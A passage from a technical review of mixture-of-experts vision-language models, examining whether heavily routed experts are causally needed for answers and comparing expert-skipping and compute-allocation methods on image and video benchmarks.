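A routing plot would highlight expert 7 because its activation count perfectly predicts explosions, even though blocking it changes nothing. The plot would not highlight expert 3, which the correct answer depends on, because its count is the same for both clips.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same mismatch in a trained network that counts objects in images. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the total from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token's vector with one from an image with a different total did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier was much less accurate, but replacing the vector did change the answer.

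*RoMod* offers one argument that the experts do more than activate when the event occurs. In the last layer, the hidden-state channels that best separate normal from anomalous clips tend to be those that vary most closely with the anomaly-related experts. The two measures have a correlation of 0.589 across channels, and their top-50 lists share up to 23 channels in a layer, compared with 1.2 expected by chance. But both measures depend on how much a channel varies across anomalous clips, which could produce part of the match. The paper relies on an intervention for causal evidence.

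### Blocking the experts

The intervention, which the researchers call a knockout, blocks experts in layers 20 to 39 at the same time. In each of these layers, they ranked the experts by how much more often they ran on anomalous clips than on normal ones, relative to each expert's usual variation. They then blocked the top 1, 5, 10 or 20 experts per layer and ran all 97,396 test clips again. As a control, they blocked the same number of random experts from outside the top 20 and averaged the results over five draws.

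They scored the result with the model's output instead of a fitted probe. The model's output layer stays the same after each knockout, whereas a retrained probe would measure what a new classifier could still recover.

| Experts blocked per layer | Average precision, top anomaly experts blocked | Average precision, random experts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.37% | 71.37% |
| 1 | 69.85% | 71.18% |
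| 5 | 67.42% | 70.85% |
| 10 | 65.58% | 70.21% |
| 20 | 64.12% | 69.45% |

So blocking the anomaly experts harms the model's own answer, and does nearly four times as much damage as blocking random experts. In the toy model's terms, the group must include some experts like Expert 3. The test does not show whether expert 199 is one of them, because the researchers never blocked it alone.

With 400 experts blocked across the 20 layers, the model keeps about 85% of its above-chance performance. The 15% loss does not show that the pathway is dominant, although Huang and colleagues call it "dominant but not exclusive". Other experts, or information that attention carries past the blocked ones, can support most of the performance.

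The control has the same weakness as the one in Ternovtsii and Bilak's suppression experiment, because some of the randomly chosen experts may rarely run on these clips. A fairer comparison would use experts that run as often as the targeted ones, but no more often during anomalies than at other times. The researchers also ranked the experts using the test annotations, then measured the loss in performance on the same clips.

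Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so if a knockout lowered the score for "Yes" equally on every clip, many answers could change to "No" while the average precision stayed the same. The researchers do not report how many answers changed, or whether the knockout also harmed answers to unrelated questions about the same clips. Without results on unrelated questions, we cannot rule out that the blocked experts are important for describing any busy scene.

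The description of the knockout leaves the method unclear because it treats setting an expert's routing score to minus infinity as equivalent to setting its weight to zero. Ge and colleagues used both methods, which differ under top-8 routing. Setting the score to minus infinity replaces the blocked expert with the next-best one, while setting the weight to zero leaves the token with fewer experts. If the weight was set to zero, the damage could come partly from less computation, although the control would share that effect if its experts were equally busy.

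The formula also applies to every token, including the frame tokens, even though the fingerprint covers only the text after the frames. The answer may have got worse because the model processed the frames less well, or because it used them less well when processing the closing text. Distinguishing between these explanations would require blocking the experts on the frame tokens alone.

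## Do answers depend on the experts used at visual tokens?

In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge and colleagues blocked experts on visual tokens alone, which the RoMod study did not do. They used still images and tested Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4 with and without chosen experts. The same expert may run on an image patch, a word of the question and a word of the answer, so removing it everywhere combines its effects in all three places. A scoped lesion removes it only at image tokens or only at text tokens, which shows where the model depends on it.

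### Experts that run almost only on images

An expert's image load is its share of all the expert selections that image tokens make in its layer. Its text load is the same share for text tokens. Ge and colleagues call an expert vision-exclusive if it meets two conditions:

image load > 10 × text load

image load > 1/E

Here E is the number of routed experts in the layer, so the second condition leaves out experts that image tokens use less than average. In Qwen3-VL, where E = 128, the average load is 0.78%, so an expert with an image load of 2% and a text load of 0.1% qualifies. Each load is a share within one kind of token, so the test set's ratio of 18 image tokens for every text token does not distort the comparison.

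By this definition, 727 of the 6,144 routed experts in Qwen3-VL are vision-exclusive, as are 144 of 1,664 in Kimi-VL and 123 of 3,840 in Gemma 4. The 727 in Qwen3-VL account for 24.8% of all expert selections for image tokens and 0.6% of those for text tokens in the same prompts.

An experiment with ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) suggests that vision-exclusive experts respond to strings of characters that are not language, whether or not the strings depict recognisable objects. ASCII art enters the model as text, yet its tokens chose these experts about as often as uniform routing would, and far more often than ordinary captions did. Shuffling the characters in each line made the pictures unrecognisable but left the routing almost unchanged.

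### Removing the vision-exclusive experts

The main tests used 120 questions from each of five sets. POPE questions are about whether an object is present, V\* questions are about small objects, and ZoomBench questions are about fine detail. MMVP uses pairs of images that a common vision encoder confuses, and TextVQA requires reading text in the image. Ge and colleagues added three harder sets for some comparisons.

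Removing all 727 vision-exclusive experts from Qwen3-VL lowered average accuracy on the five sets by less than one percentage point. POPE stayed at 92.5%, and V\* rose from 83.3% to 84.2%. Removing random sets of the same size in each layer lowered the average by 2.4 points. In Kimi-VL, accuracy rose by 1.8 points without the vision-exclusive experts and by 0.2 without random ones. In Gemma 4, each removal lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. But accuracy on MMVP fell by 5.8 points in Gemma 4, more than chance differences between questions would easily explain.

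These tests can detect a large loss in accuracy but could miss a true loss of one or two points. Suppose a lesion changes whether the answer is correct for 6% of the 600 questions, with gains and losses about equally common. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then √(0.06/600) = 0.01, or one point.

The random sets are also a harsh control, because Ge and colleagues drew them from all experts outside the vision-exclusive set, including some that text tokens depend on. The 727 experts that the model used least are a more informative comparison. Removing them lowered scores on the five sets by about one point, much the same as removing the experts that handle a quarter of image routing.

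For most of these results, the researchers re-routed each token to its next-best experts, so the expert count stayed at eight. Setting the removed experts' outputs to zero gave similar results. Because the 727 experts receive 24.8% of image selections, zeroing them reduces the average number of experts contributing to an image token from eight to about six. Qwen3-VL therefore tolerates losing about a quarter of its expert computation on images, at least when these are the experts removed.

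### Image positions and text positions

The position of a lesion matters because many of the experts most heavily used for images in Qwen3-VL also process text. Ge and colleagues took the 16 experts with the highest image load in each layer, 768 in total. Of these, 344 are vision-exclusive and 424 are dual-use, meaning that text tokens are also routed to them. The two groups handle similar shares of image routing, 16.5% and 17.7%.

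Removing the 344 vision-exclusive experts everywhere lowered the average score on eight sets of questions by 0.7 points, while removing the 424 dual-use experts lowered it by 31.5 points. A plot of image routing would give the two groups about equal prominence, even though the answers depend far more on the dual-use experts.

Accuracy fell by 1.0 point when the researchers removed the dual-use experts only at image positions, and by 30.0 points when they removed them only at text positions, which include the question and the answer. Removing them at text positions also lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions without images, by 22 points. These experts therefore do general work that the model needs to answer questions with or without images, and their heavy use on image patches contributes little to the answers.

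The most drastic version silenced every routed expert in every layer, first at image positions and then at text positions. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The column for the other four sets is an average calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Image positions, all five sets | Image positions, TextVQA | Image positions, other four sets | Text positions, all five sets |
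|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | −3.0 | −11.7 | −0.8 | −45.0 |
| Kimi-VL | −2.0 | −16.7 | +1.7 | −37.2 |
| Gemma 4 | −25.5 | −55.0 | −18.1 | −37.0 |

When the experts are turned off at image positions in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, most or all of the performance loss is on tasks that require reading text. Turning them off made little difference on the other four sets. Because Qwen3-VL has no shared experts, its image tokens then went through all 48 layers with no feed-forward computation. They still received information through attention, and the text tokens could still attend to them.

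Unlike the other models, Gemma 4 lost 18.1 points even on the sets that do not focus on text, although its dense shared expert kept running at every image position. Yet its 123 vision-exclusive experts were as dispensable as those in the other models.

Silencing all experts at text positions reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy to about chance, with 50.8% on POPE's yes-or-no questions and 26.0% on ARC-Easy. Because this lesion disabled the model altogether, a 45-point loss does not measure how much visual processing happens at text tokens. Lesioning the dual-use experts is more selective, but it also harms tasks without images.

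### Degeneracy

Ge and colleagues explain the results with degeneracy, a concept from biology. A system is degenerate if structurally different parts can perform the same function. *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* gives the example of reading aloud, which a person can do by sounding out the letters or by recognising the whole word. The two strategies engage different brain regions. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* uses lifting a cup to separate degeneracy from redundancy. Being able to use either hand is degenerate, while using both at once is redundant.

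Lesions are harder to interpret when several systems can do the same task, a property called degeneracy. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers once hoped that brain activity would identify the regions sufficient for a task and that lesions would identify the regions necessary for it. With degeneracy, there may be no single region that is both.

A toy layer that runs one expert per token shows the problem. Experts A and B can each write "red" into a patch's vector, but Expert C cannot. The router ranks A first, then B, then C.

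| Blocked experts | Expert that runs | Is "red" in the vector? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | Yes |
| A | B | Yes |
| B | A | Yes |
| A and B | C | No |

Blocking A or B alone changes nothing, although the answer needs one of them. A routing plot would show only A.

Gemma 4 behaves like this layer. Removing its vision-exclusive experts does little harm, but removing all experts at image positions does a lot, so other experts can probably take over the work. If Qwen3-VL answers most questions about as well with no experts at image positions, as the evidence suggests, then those experts do little that would need replacing. Ge and colleagues call both cases "degeneracy", but only the first requires one expert to replace another.

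An expert might also be dispensable because it receives only blank patches or produces almost nothing. Ge and colleagues checked both possibilities in Qwen3-VL. In V\*, a box marks the object that each question is about. Patches inside the box used vision-exclusive experts at 2.7 times the uniform rate, compared with 2.3 times for the background. The rate also rose with the amount of detail in a patch. The vision-exclusive experts' outputs averaged 0.175 times the size of the input, close to the 0.164 for all experts.

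In one V\* example, the model gave the correct answer with probability 1.00 and still answered correctly without the 727 experts. A heatmap of where those experts were used would have highlighted informative parts of the picture, and a viewer could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of the answer.

Studying whole experts may miss some kinds of specialisation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* describes removing individual neurons spread over many experts. Removing the 10% of neurons most closely linked to code lowered scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models. Removing the same number of low-importance neurons lowered them by less than five points. A small set of neurons scattered across Gemma 4's experts could be essential for vision in the same way. This objection is weaker for Qwen3-VL, because silencing every expert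 at image positions also silenced all of the experts' neurons there.

### Use and need in text models

Text models show a similar gap between how much an expert runs and how much its removal matters. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) ranked the active experts in three models by a statistic such as how often each expert runs overall. At each of 200 token positions per test, they compared the effect of removing the highest-ranked active expert with that of removing the lowest-ranked. None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic showed a reliable difference.

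The router's weight for the particular token did better in the last layer of OLMoE, where removing the most heavily weighted expert did more harm. The same test showed no reliable effect in OLMoE's other tested layers or in the other two models, so plotting weights instead of counts would not generally solve the problem.

Engmann and colleagues also removed seven of a token's eight experts in a single layer of OLMoE. In the tested layers from 0 to 9, this raised the average prediction error by less than 0.083 nats, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by at most 8%. In the last layer, the error rose by 0.431 nats, and that probability fell by 35%.

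This is compatible with the collapse that Ge and colleagues saw at text positions, because they silenced all experts in every layer, while the OLMoE test changed only one layer and left the others intact to compensate. An experiment on one layer can therefore understate how much the model depends on its experts as a whole.

### How load balancing creates the set

Ge and colleagues argue that load balancing explains why the model uses its vision-exclusive experts so much even if it hardly needs them. Image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, so a router can easily even out the load by spreading image tokens over experts that are not needed for text. They tested this idea in two ways.

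The first experiment continued training Qwen3-VL on text dialogues alone for 1,200 steps. The design follows studies showing that reading Braille activates the visual part of the brain in people who have lost their sight. If the idle experts were useful for processing text, the model should start routing more text tokens to them.

This training moved little text onto the vision-exclusive experts. Their share of text selections was 2.7% before training, and it rose to only 3.1% with no balancing penalty and 4.5% with the strongest penalty. Uniform routing would have given 11.8%. Adding a balancing correction directly to the routing scores raised the share to 11.3%, but the model's predictions of text became slightly worse.

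Routing shifted by the same amount when the vision-exclusive experts were frozen during training, so the router had changed its choices without those experts adapting to text. Accuracy on images stayed within a few questions of its original level, but this is weak evidence for each set because the checks used only 40 questions per set, so one question changes accuracy by 2.5 points. The training was also far shorter than such a model's original training.

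The second experiment tested Kimi-VL's learned balancing correction, which stays active after training. Suppose Expert A has a score of 0.60 with no correction, and Expert B has a score of 0.58 with a correction of 0.05. The router then selects B over A because B's corrected score is 0.63, even though A is the better match for the token by uncorrected score.

When Ge and colleagues set all these corrections to zero, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, 40 of them from the original set. Image tokens also concentrated on fewer experts, with the eight most used in each layer handling 54% of image selections, up from 27%. Accuracy changed by at most five points on any question set, which is within the noise for 120 questions.

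Most of the set therefore depends on the correction, which does not improve the answers. But the experiment does not show what Kimi-VL would have learned without balancing, because all its experts were trained with the correction. The remaining 53 experts could be in the set because of that training or because they specialize in images.

A frame in a frame plot may therefore activate more distinct experts partly because the model has learned to spread visual tokens widely across experts. With the correction switched off, the same frame would probably activate fewer experts, and the answer would usually stay the same.

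### Feed-forward computation in dense models

Dense models help show whether the small losses in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL are specific to mixture-of-experts models. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 with the feed-forward updates of image tokens disabled. The model's average score fell from 52.7 to 51.4. Its score for reading text fell from 36.9 to 35.4, while its score on hallucination tests rose slightly.

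One reason may be that image tokens already contain much of the necessary information when they enter the language model. In small tests by Fan and colleagues, a single patch could carry an object's identity, its colour and a short piece of text. They also found that image vectors are much larger than text vectors, so an update of ordinary size changes them little. If the same holds for Qwen3-VL, it could explain why an expert's normal output can have almost no effect.

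In *AdaVSkip*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) skipped the feed-forward step for image tokens in one layer at a time and measured the change in the model's answer probabilities. The step mattered in only a few layers on POPE but in many more on TextVQA. This fits the exception Ge and colleagues found for reading text.

In *Look Less, Reason More*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, arguing that attention among image tokens becomes redundant in deep layers while the feed-forward step remains essential. Their method, which skips only attention, preserved 94.2% of Qwen2.5-VL's performance, compared with 87.1% for a method that skips both steps.

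The two methods also choose their layers differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to the feed-forward step alone. The two sides agree at least on reading text. Ma and colleagues illustrate the damage with a model that misreads the word "CANARY" in an image as "Canyon".

### Routing Distraction

*Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the claim that routing matters little for images. The study gave 500 mathematics problems to Qwen3-VL, first as text and then as pictures of the same text. The model's accuracy was 92.8% with plain text, 89.0% with a printed font, 88.2% with a handwritten font and 87.4% with a grid behind the handwriting.

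The researchers used a language model to sort the errors on problems that Qwen3-VL had solved as text but failed as pictures. The language model classified about 70% of them as faulty reasoning and the rest as misreading. These percentages come from only 22 to 29 errors for each kind of picture.

To explain the reasoning errors, Xu and colleagues looked for experts that run much more often on mathematical text than on general text. Most were in the middle layers. In those layers, routing for pictures differed most from routing for text when accuracy was lowest. They propose that pictures draw tokens away from the experts needed for reasoning, which they call Routing Distraction. The correlation rests on only three kinds of picture, so testing the idea requires an intervention.

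They raised the routing scores of the subject's experts as follows:

r′ = r + λ · s

Here r is the expert's original score, s is the standard deviation of all scores in the layer, and λ sets the strength of the boost. With λ = 0.5, an expert with a score of 1.0 in a layer where s = 0.8 gets a new score of 1.4, which may move it into the top eight. The control gives the same boost to random experts. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of picture problems.

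| Model | No boost | Random experts boosted | Subject experts boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 28.65% | 27.84% | 31.01% |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.24% | 56.25% | 60.72% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93% | 47.14% | 49.10% |

The largest gain from this method was 3.17 points, or 25 of 788 problems, for Kimi-VL on a set of geometry and graph problems. Other gains are small in absolute terms. Qwen3-VL's 2.15-point gain in chemistry, for example, is two of 93 questions. The researchers also had to find suitable layers and strengths for each model by experiment, which could make the gains look larger than they would be on new problems.

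Even so, boosting the subject's experts helped on average in all three models, while boosting random experts did not. So the choice of experts can affect answers about images. Ge and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they found a strong dependence on experts at text positions.

Xu and colleagues applied their boost both at image tokens and while the model wrote out its solution, which is where most of the reasoning takes place. The boost favoured experts chosen for their use on text, whereas the experts that Ge and colleagues found most dispensable are those hardly used on text. The two studies are consistent on these points.

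They do conflict over the cause of the errors. Under the Routing Distraction hypothesis, sending image tokens to the wrong experts should hurt accuracy. Yet when Ge and colleagues routed Qwen3-VL's image tokens away from the 16 experts per layer that those tokens used most, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on the five main sets.

The difference in tasks could explain this. Most of the questions Ge and colleagues used need only a one-word or one-letter answer, and the researchers scored the first token of that answer. The pictures of mathematics problems require long reasoning and also reading text, the one skill that needed experts at image positions in every model. Applying the boost only to image tokens, and then only to generated tokens, would show which explanation is right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish strict causality.

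### From still images to video frames

Heavy use of an expert on a patch of a still image does not show that the answer depends on that expert. The same should hold for video frames, but nobody has published an experiment that disables experts only at frame tokens. A video model might need experts at those tokens for work that a single image never requires, such as following a movement.

The closest experiment on video blocks attention instead of experts. In *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave several dense models 32 frames per video. Blocking attention between frames, or between patches of the same frame, had little effect on accuracy. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the video in all layers reduced scores to 48–70% of their original level. The models therefore collect most of the video information they need at the text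 tokens, which is consistent with the dependence on text positions in still-image models.

Gou and colleagues removed all video tokens from LLaVA-Video after layer 18 of 28, so the frames received no processing, including feed-forward computation, in the last ten layers. Scores on three sets of video questions fell by at most 0.4 points. The experiment did not test the first 18 layers, where a model without experts for its frames might still fail.

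A routing plot averaged over all layers would weight those last ten layers the same as the others. If a mixture-of-experts video model worked like LLaVA-Video, more than a third of the expert selections in the plot could be irrelevant to the answer.

The models in Ge and colleagues' study also use a fixed number of experts per token. The study's lesions show what happens when a model loses experts it always had in training, but not whether an adaptive model benefits from using more experts for some frames. An adaptive model could have learned to rely on the extra experts, or to use them where they make no difference, much as load balancing leads Qwen3-VL to use experts it can do without.

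Gemma 4 is the clearest reason not to assume a general rule. Its image tokens use a narrow range of experts, but this does not explain why it depends on those experts. Without its balancing correction, Kimi-VL's routing is just as narrow, and silencing its experts at image positions lowered its score by only 3.8 points.

Another possible cause is the number of tokens per image, which was at most 280 in Gemma 4, compared with 1,280 in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Kimi-VL. A token that represents a larger part of the picture may need more processing. If so, the experts could matter even more for video, where Google DeepMind recommends lower token budgets than for still images. Ge and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the cause open. Repeating the lesion on Gemma 4 with several token budgets would test it directly.

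Video also contains text, such as scoreboards, street signs and subtitles. Suppose a football clip shows the score in a corner of some frames, and the questions ask for either the score or the colour of a team's shirts. If the results for images carry over to video, silencing the experts on the frames with the scoreboard should harm answers about the score in all three models. Silencing them on frames that show the shirts should harm answers about the colour much more in Gemma 4 than in the other two.

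## Does an uneven allocation beat an equal one at the same cost?

Silencing experts on some frames changes both how much computation a model does and where it does it. Comparing allocations with the same total computation isolates the effect of where it is done. If extra experts help most on certain tokens, a model that gives those tokens more experts and the others fewer should answer better than one that gives every token the same number.

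Methods that skip experts allow this comparison. They take a model trained with ordinary top-k routing and, at test time, skip some of the k experts chosen for each token. The model's weights stay the same, so two allocations differ only in which experts run.

Steimle, Elsken and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Skip the Baseline*, measure cost as the average number of routed experts per token, over T tokens and L layers:

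K_eff = Σ kₜₗ / (T · L)

Here kₜₗ is the number of experts that run for token t in layer l. This measure leaves out attention, which often takes more time than the experts. In *DecoMoE*, Tan, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that in most layers of a model that processes images, attention took about 57–68% of the time and the experts about 18–26%.

### How MoDES skips experts

The MoDES method first measures how much each layer matters. It switches off all the experts in one layer at a time, runs the model on 1,024 examples from GQA, a set of questions about images, and calculates how much the output probabilities differ from the full model's. The average difference is the layer's importance, α, which MoDES rescales so that the values for all layers add up to one.

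At test time, each of a token's k selected experts gets a score that combines this importance with the router's probability π:

s = α · π

The expert runs only if its score reaches a threshold. Text tokens and image tokens have separate thresholds, and video frames count as images.

Suppose α is 0.06 in an early layer and 0.01 in a deep one, and the thresholds are 0.004 for image tokens and 0.0008 for text tokens. In both layers, a token's three selected experts have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

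| Layer | Scores | Experts if it is an image token | Experts if it is a text token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.012, 0.006, 0.003 | 2 | 3 |
| Deep | 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005 | 0 | 2 |

MoDES picks the two thresholds from a grid of 100 values each, using the pair that changes the model's output least while skipping at least a target share of experts. Raising either threshold never reduces the number skipped, so the search needs to evaluate only those of the 10,000 pairs that just reach the target.

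This rule does not measure relevance to the question. The layer's importance and the thresholds are the same for every video, so two image tokens in the same layer can get different numbers of experts only if their router probabilities differ. As with null experts, a token whose probabilities are spread evenly tends to get few experts or none.

Huang and colleagues tested MoDES on eight sets of image questions and five of video questions. When MoDES skipped 88% of experts, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B used just under one expert per token on average and kept 97.33% of its original performance. The best earlier method, MC-MoE, designed for text models, kept 86.66%, and ordinary routing with k = 1 kept 60.11%.

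The table gives averages over the five video sets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Experts skipped | Full model | MoDES | MC-MoE | k = 1 for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 88% | 56.9 | 56.5 | 49.1 | 33.7 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 88% | 58.0 | 57.2 | 49.9 | 32.7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 83% | 63.8 | 62.7 | 55.3 | 41.4 |

On video, MoDES beats the equal allocation by more than 20 points in all three models, with about the same amount of computation. But it allocates experts unevenly between text and images, between layers and between individual tokens, and any of these could produce the gain. The k = 1 comparison is also harsh, because it takes most of the experts away from the question and the answer as well as from the frames.

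### Text tokens and image tokens

Steimle and colleagues tested a simpler explanation with a baseline that uses two fixed numbers, one for text tokens and one for image tokens. It treats all image tokens alike in every layer and needs no calibration. They ran it on Qwen3-VL with six sets of image questions, most of which involve reading charts, documents or other text.

| Experts per text token | Experts per image token | Performance lost |
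|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | Less than 1.8% |
| 8 | 1 | About 4.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 19.1% |
| 1 | 1 | More than 30% |

The allocation in the second row uses 1.08 experts per token on average, barely more than the 1.00 in the last row, because image tokens make up most of the input. In DocVQA's document questions, for example, only 0.6% of the prompt tokens are text, so seven extra experts for each of them raise the average by 0.04. The extra experts for text tokens recover more than 85% of the performance lost with k = 1 for all tokens.

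When tokens averaged at least one expert each, the fixed baseline generally matched or beat MoDES, so it recovered all of MoDES's advantage over equal allocation. The fixed baseline and MoDES also distribute experts similarly. MoDES kept nearly all eight experts for text tokens and skipped experts mostly on image tokens. NAEE, an earlier method that does not distinguish between text and images, gave image tokens slightly more experts than text tokens and did much worse.

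MoDES still outperformed the fixed baseline on the cognition part of the MME benchmark and at averages below one expert per token. The fixed baseline can go that low only by giving image tokens no experts, which lowers performance by 19.1%. This loss is much larger than the one Steimle and colleagues found with one expert, and it is consistent with the earlier evidence that reading text in images needs experts at image positions. MoDES's headline result, at 88% skipping, averages just under one expert per token, so the fixed baseline does not fully account for it.

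The amount of computation MoDES uses is also hard to fix in advance. Thresholds calibrated for an average of 1.20 experts per token produced an average of 0.58 on the six image sets and 7.96 on GSM8K, which contains only text. A fair comparison therefore has to count the experts used during the test.

In *FastMMoE*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between text and images with a milder cut. From the third layer onwards, they reduced the number of experts per token in InternVL3.5 from eight to four. The average score over four image sets fell by 0.7 points when they cut only image tokens, 2.7 points for only text tokens, and 3.5 points for both. Cutting text did about four times as much harm as cutting images, and it saved less computation because there are far fewer text tokens.

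Xia and colleagues explain the tolerance of image tokens partly by their flatter routing weights. In their model of the effect, the experts' outputs have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. If a are the routing weights in descending order, keeping the first m of K experts turns the layer's output by an angle θ, where

cos θ = √(a₁² + … + aₘ²) / √(a₁² + … + a_K²)

Keeping four of eight experts turns the output by 45 degrees if the weights are equal, but by only about 18 degrees if they are 0.30, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05. Flat weights are therefore the worst case in this formula, and image tokens should suffer more from the cut, not less. A better explanation is that the feed-forward step changes the direction of image tokens less than that of text tokens, as Huang and colleagues found in *MoDES*, so skipping it does less damage.

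*DecoMoE* also reports that image tokens spread widely over the experts in Qwen3-VL. Covering half of the routing weight took about 120 to 128 of a layer's 128 experts for image tokens, but generally 50 to 80 for text tokens. These counts can't be the size of the smallest set of experts that holds half of the total weight, because 64 would be enough even if all 128 were used equally. They probably combine the experts that different tokens need, in which case the count would be higher for images because there are more image tokens. Either way, the counts describe the variety of experts used across tokens, and each image token still uses eight.

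### Layers

An ablation of MoDES on Kimi-VL helps separate the effect of layers from that of text and images. Every rule in the table skips about 83% of experts, except the one in the last row, which skips none.

| Rule | LongVideoBench | Video-MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 for every token | 43.83 | 24.56 |
| One threshold | 54.67 | 40.33 |
| One threshold and layer importance | 60.02 | 43.87 |
| Separate thresholds for text and images | 61.16 | 45.08 |
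| Separate thresholds and layer importance (MoDES) | 62.60 | 47.11 |
| Full model | 63.13 | 49.33 |

Accounting for layer importance adds 5.35 points on LongVideoBench when text and images share a threshold, but 1.44 when they have separate ones. On Video-MMMU, it adds 3.54 points with a shared threshold and 2.03 with separate ones. This is some evidence that using more experts in some layers than in others helps on video for the same total computation, although much of the benefit overlaps with that of favouring text tokens.

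MoDES mostly keeps experts in the early layers, where removing them does more damage. Xia and colleagues' results for InternVL3.5 show that taking this idea too far is harmful. They kept all eight experts for image tokens in the first layers and used fewer in all later layers. Three allocations use a similar total number of experts across the model's 48 layers.

| First layers with 8 experts | Experts in each later layer | Total per image token | Average score on six image sets |
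|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 78.57 |
| 20 | 2 | 216 | 77.30 |
| 25 | 1 | 223 | 73.88 |

The full model uses 384 experts and scores 79.16. The most uneven allocation scores lowest even though it uses the most experts of the three. This is probably because a token's first few experts contribute much more than its last few, so cutting a deep layer from four experts to one loses more than the extra experts in an early layer can add.

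### Individual tokens

In the Kimi-VL ablation, a single threshold scores 54.67 on LongVideoBench, against 43.83 with k = 1 for every token. The threshold lets the number of experts vary from token to token, so the gain may reflect choosing the right tokens. It could also reflect using more experts on text tokens than on image tokens, even though the same threshold applies to both. In InternVL3.5, Xia and colleagues found that the top expert often had 27–30% of the selected experts' total weight for text tokens, but only 16–19% for image tokens. If Kimi-VL's router behaves similarly, more experts will pass the threshold on text tokens, and part of the gain will come from the difference between text and images.

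Text-only tests avoid this problem. Steimle and colleagues compared four skipping methods against a lower fixed k in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4. One method, which they call the Allocator, predicts from a token's vector how many experts the token needs. Unlike the importance network in *AnyExperts*, it learns by comparing the results of using different numbers of experts, through reinforcement learning with a penalty for each expert used.

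None of the four methods consistently beat the equal allocation. The largest gain, about 2.6 percentage points, came at averages so low that the model had already lost 50–65% of its performance. MoDES and DiEP, which accounts for similarity between experts, mostly did worse than a fixed k. Calibrating the methods on the benchmarks' own training data helped some of them, but not enough to change the result.

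These models were trained with eight experts for every token, so a model trained with varying numbers might make better use of an uneven allocation. *AnyExperts* trains its model that way, but its comparisons with fixed k also do not isolate the effect of choosing which tokens get more experts. Steimle and colleagues did not test the Allocator on images. Its choices are scored by how well the model predicts the next token, and models of this kind are not trained to predict image tokens.

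For image tokens, which experts run can matter more than how many. The full InternVL3.5, which runs eight experts per image token, averaged about 80.7 on four image sets. When Xia and colleagues kept only the four highest-weighted experts for each image token, the model averaged 80.03. It averaged 79.02 with four chosen at random and 74.16 with the four lowest-weighted. A plot of expert counts would be identical for these three reduced versions.

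### Questions and frames

*DecoMoE* varies the computation between questions. After every fourth layer, a small classifier uses the text tokens' vectors to predict whether the model still needs the image. If the prediction is no, the model drops all image tokens from the remaining layers. The text tokens come after the image, so the prediction can depend on the question even in a model that processes the image first.

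In one example, the model dropped the image of a fire hydrant after layer 18 when asked whether the hydrant was there, but kept it until layer 42 when asked to read its identification number. The model also kept a tiny image of four Chinese characters until layer 42, but kept a snowy scene with about 4,000 tokens only until layer 26. How long the model needs the image therefore depends on both the image and the task, and the number of image tokens does not predict it.

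Tan and colleagues also compared this with dropping the image at a fixed layer. Both versions dropped it after about 28 layers on average and then used about 35 of the 128 experts. The adaptive version used about 2% more computation and kept 97.83% of the full model's performance, compared with 96.18% for the fixed one. The comparison covers only three image sets, and the classifier's training used examples from one of them, POPE. The adaptive version was also ahead on the other two, by 2.4 points on HallusionBench and 0.8 on AI2D.

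This is evidence for adapting computation to the question when total computation is nearly equal. But the model drops all image tokens at the same layer, so the method cannot give one part of an image more computation than another. If it were applied to video in the same way, it would give every frame the same computation.

None of these studies isolates the effect of allocation between frames. MoDES may give some frames more experts than others, but Huang and colleagues report the number by layer and by type of token, not by frame. Steimle and colleagues ran one test on video, with one expert for every image token and six for every text token. Qwen3-VL scored 69.95% on MVBench with these settings and 71.40% with all its experts. If the full model is close to the best that any allocation can achieve, favouring the right frames could recover at most about 1.45 points without using more computation.

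Two studies compare ways of dividing the same amount of computation among frames, but neither varies the number of experts per token. *VideoRouter* improved accuracy on LongVideoBench by giving relevant frames more tokens within a fixed limit. The added tokens also carry more visual detail, so the gain does not show that those frames needed more computation.

The other study, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026), has "expert routing" in its title, but there the term means sending a question to a different, separately trained model. The study also tested ways of choosing which eight frames to show a dense model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 900 questions about long videos, using the question to help choose frames scored 1.2 points higher than spacing them evenly, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +4.1. The method always kept four evenly spaced frames, which limited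 its possible gain. The result also depends on how well the method recognised the relevant frames.

A direct test could record how many experts MoDES gives each image token of a clip in each layer, then shuffle these numbers within each layer. One version would shuffle them among the tokens of each frame, which keeps every frame's total but removes any benefit from favouring particular tokens. Another would shuffle them across the whole clip, which also evens out the frames. Each token would use its highest-ranked experts up to its new number. Both versions would use the same amount of computation in each layer, so any further drop in performance in the second would come from evening out the frames.

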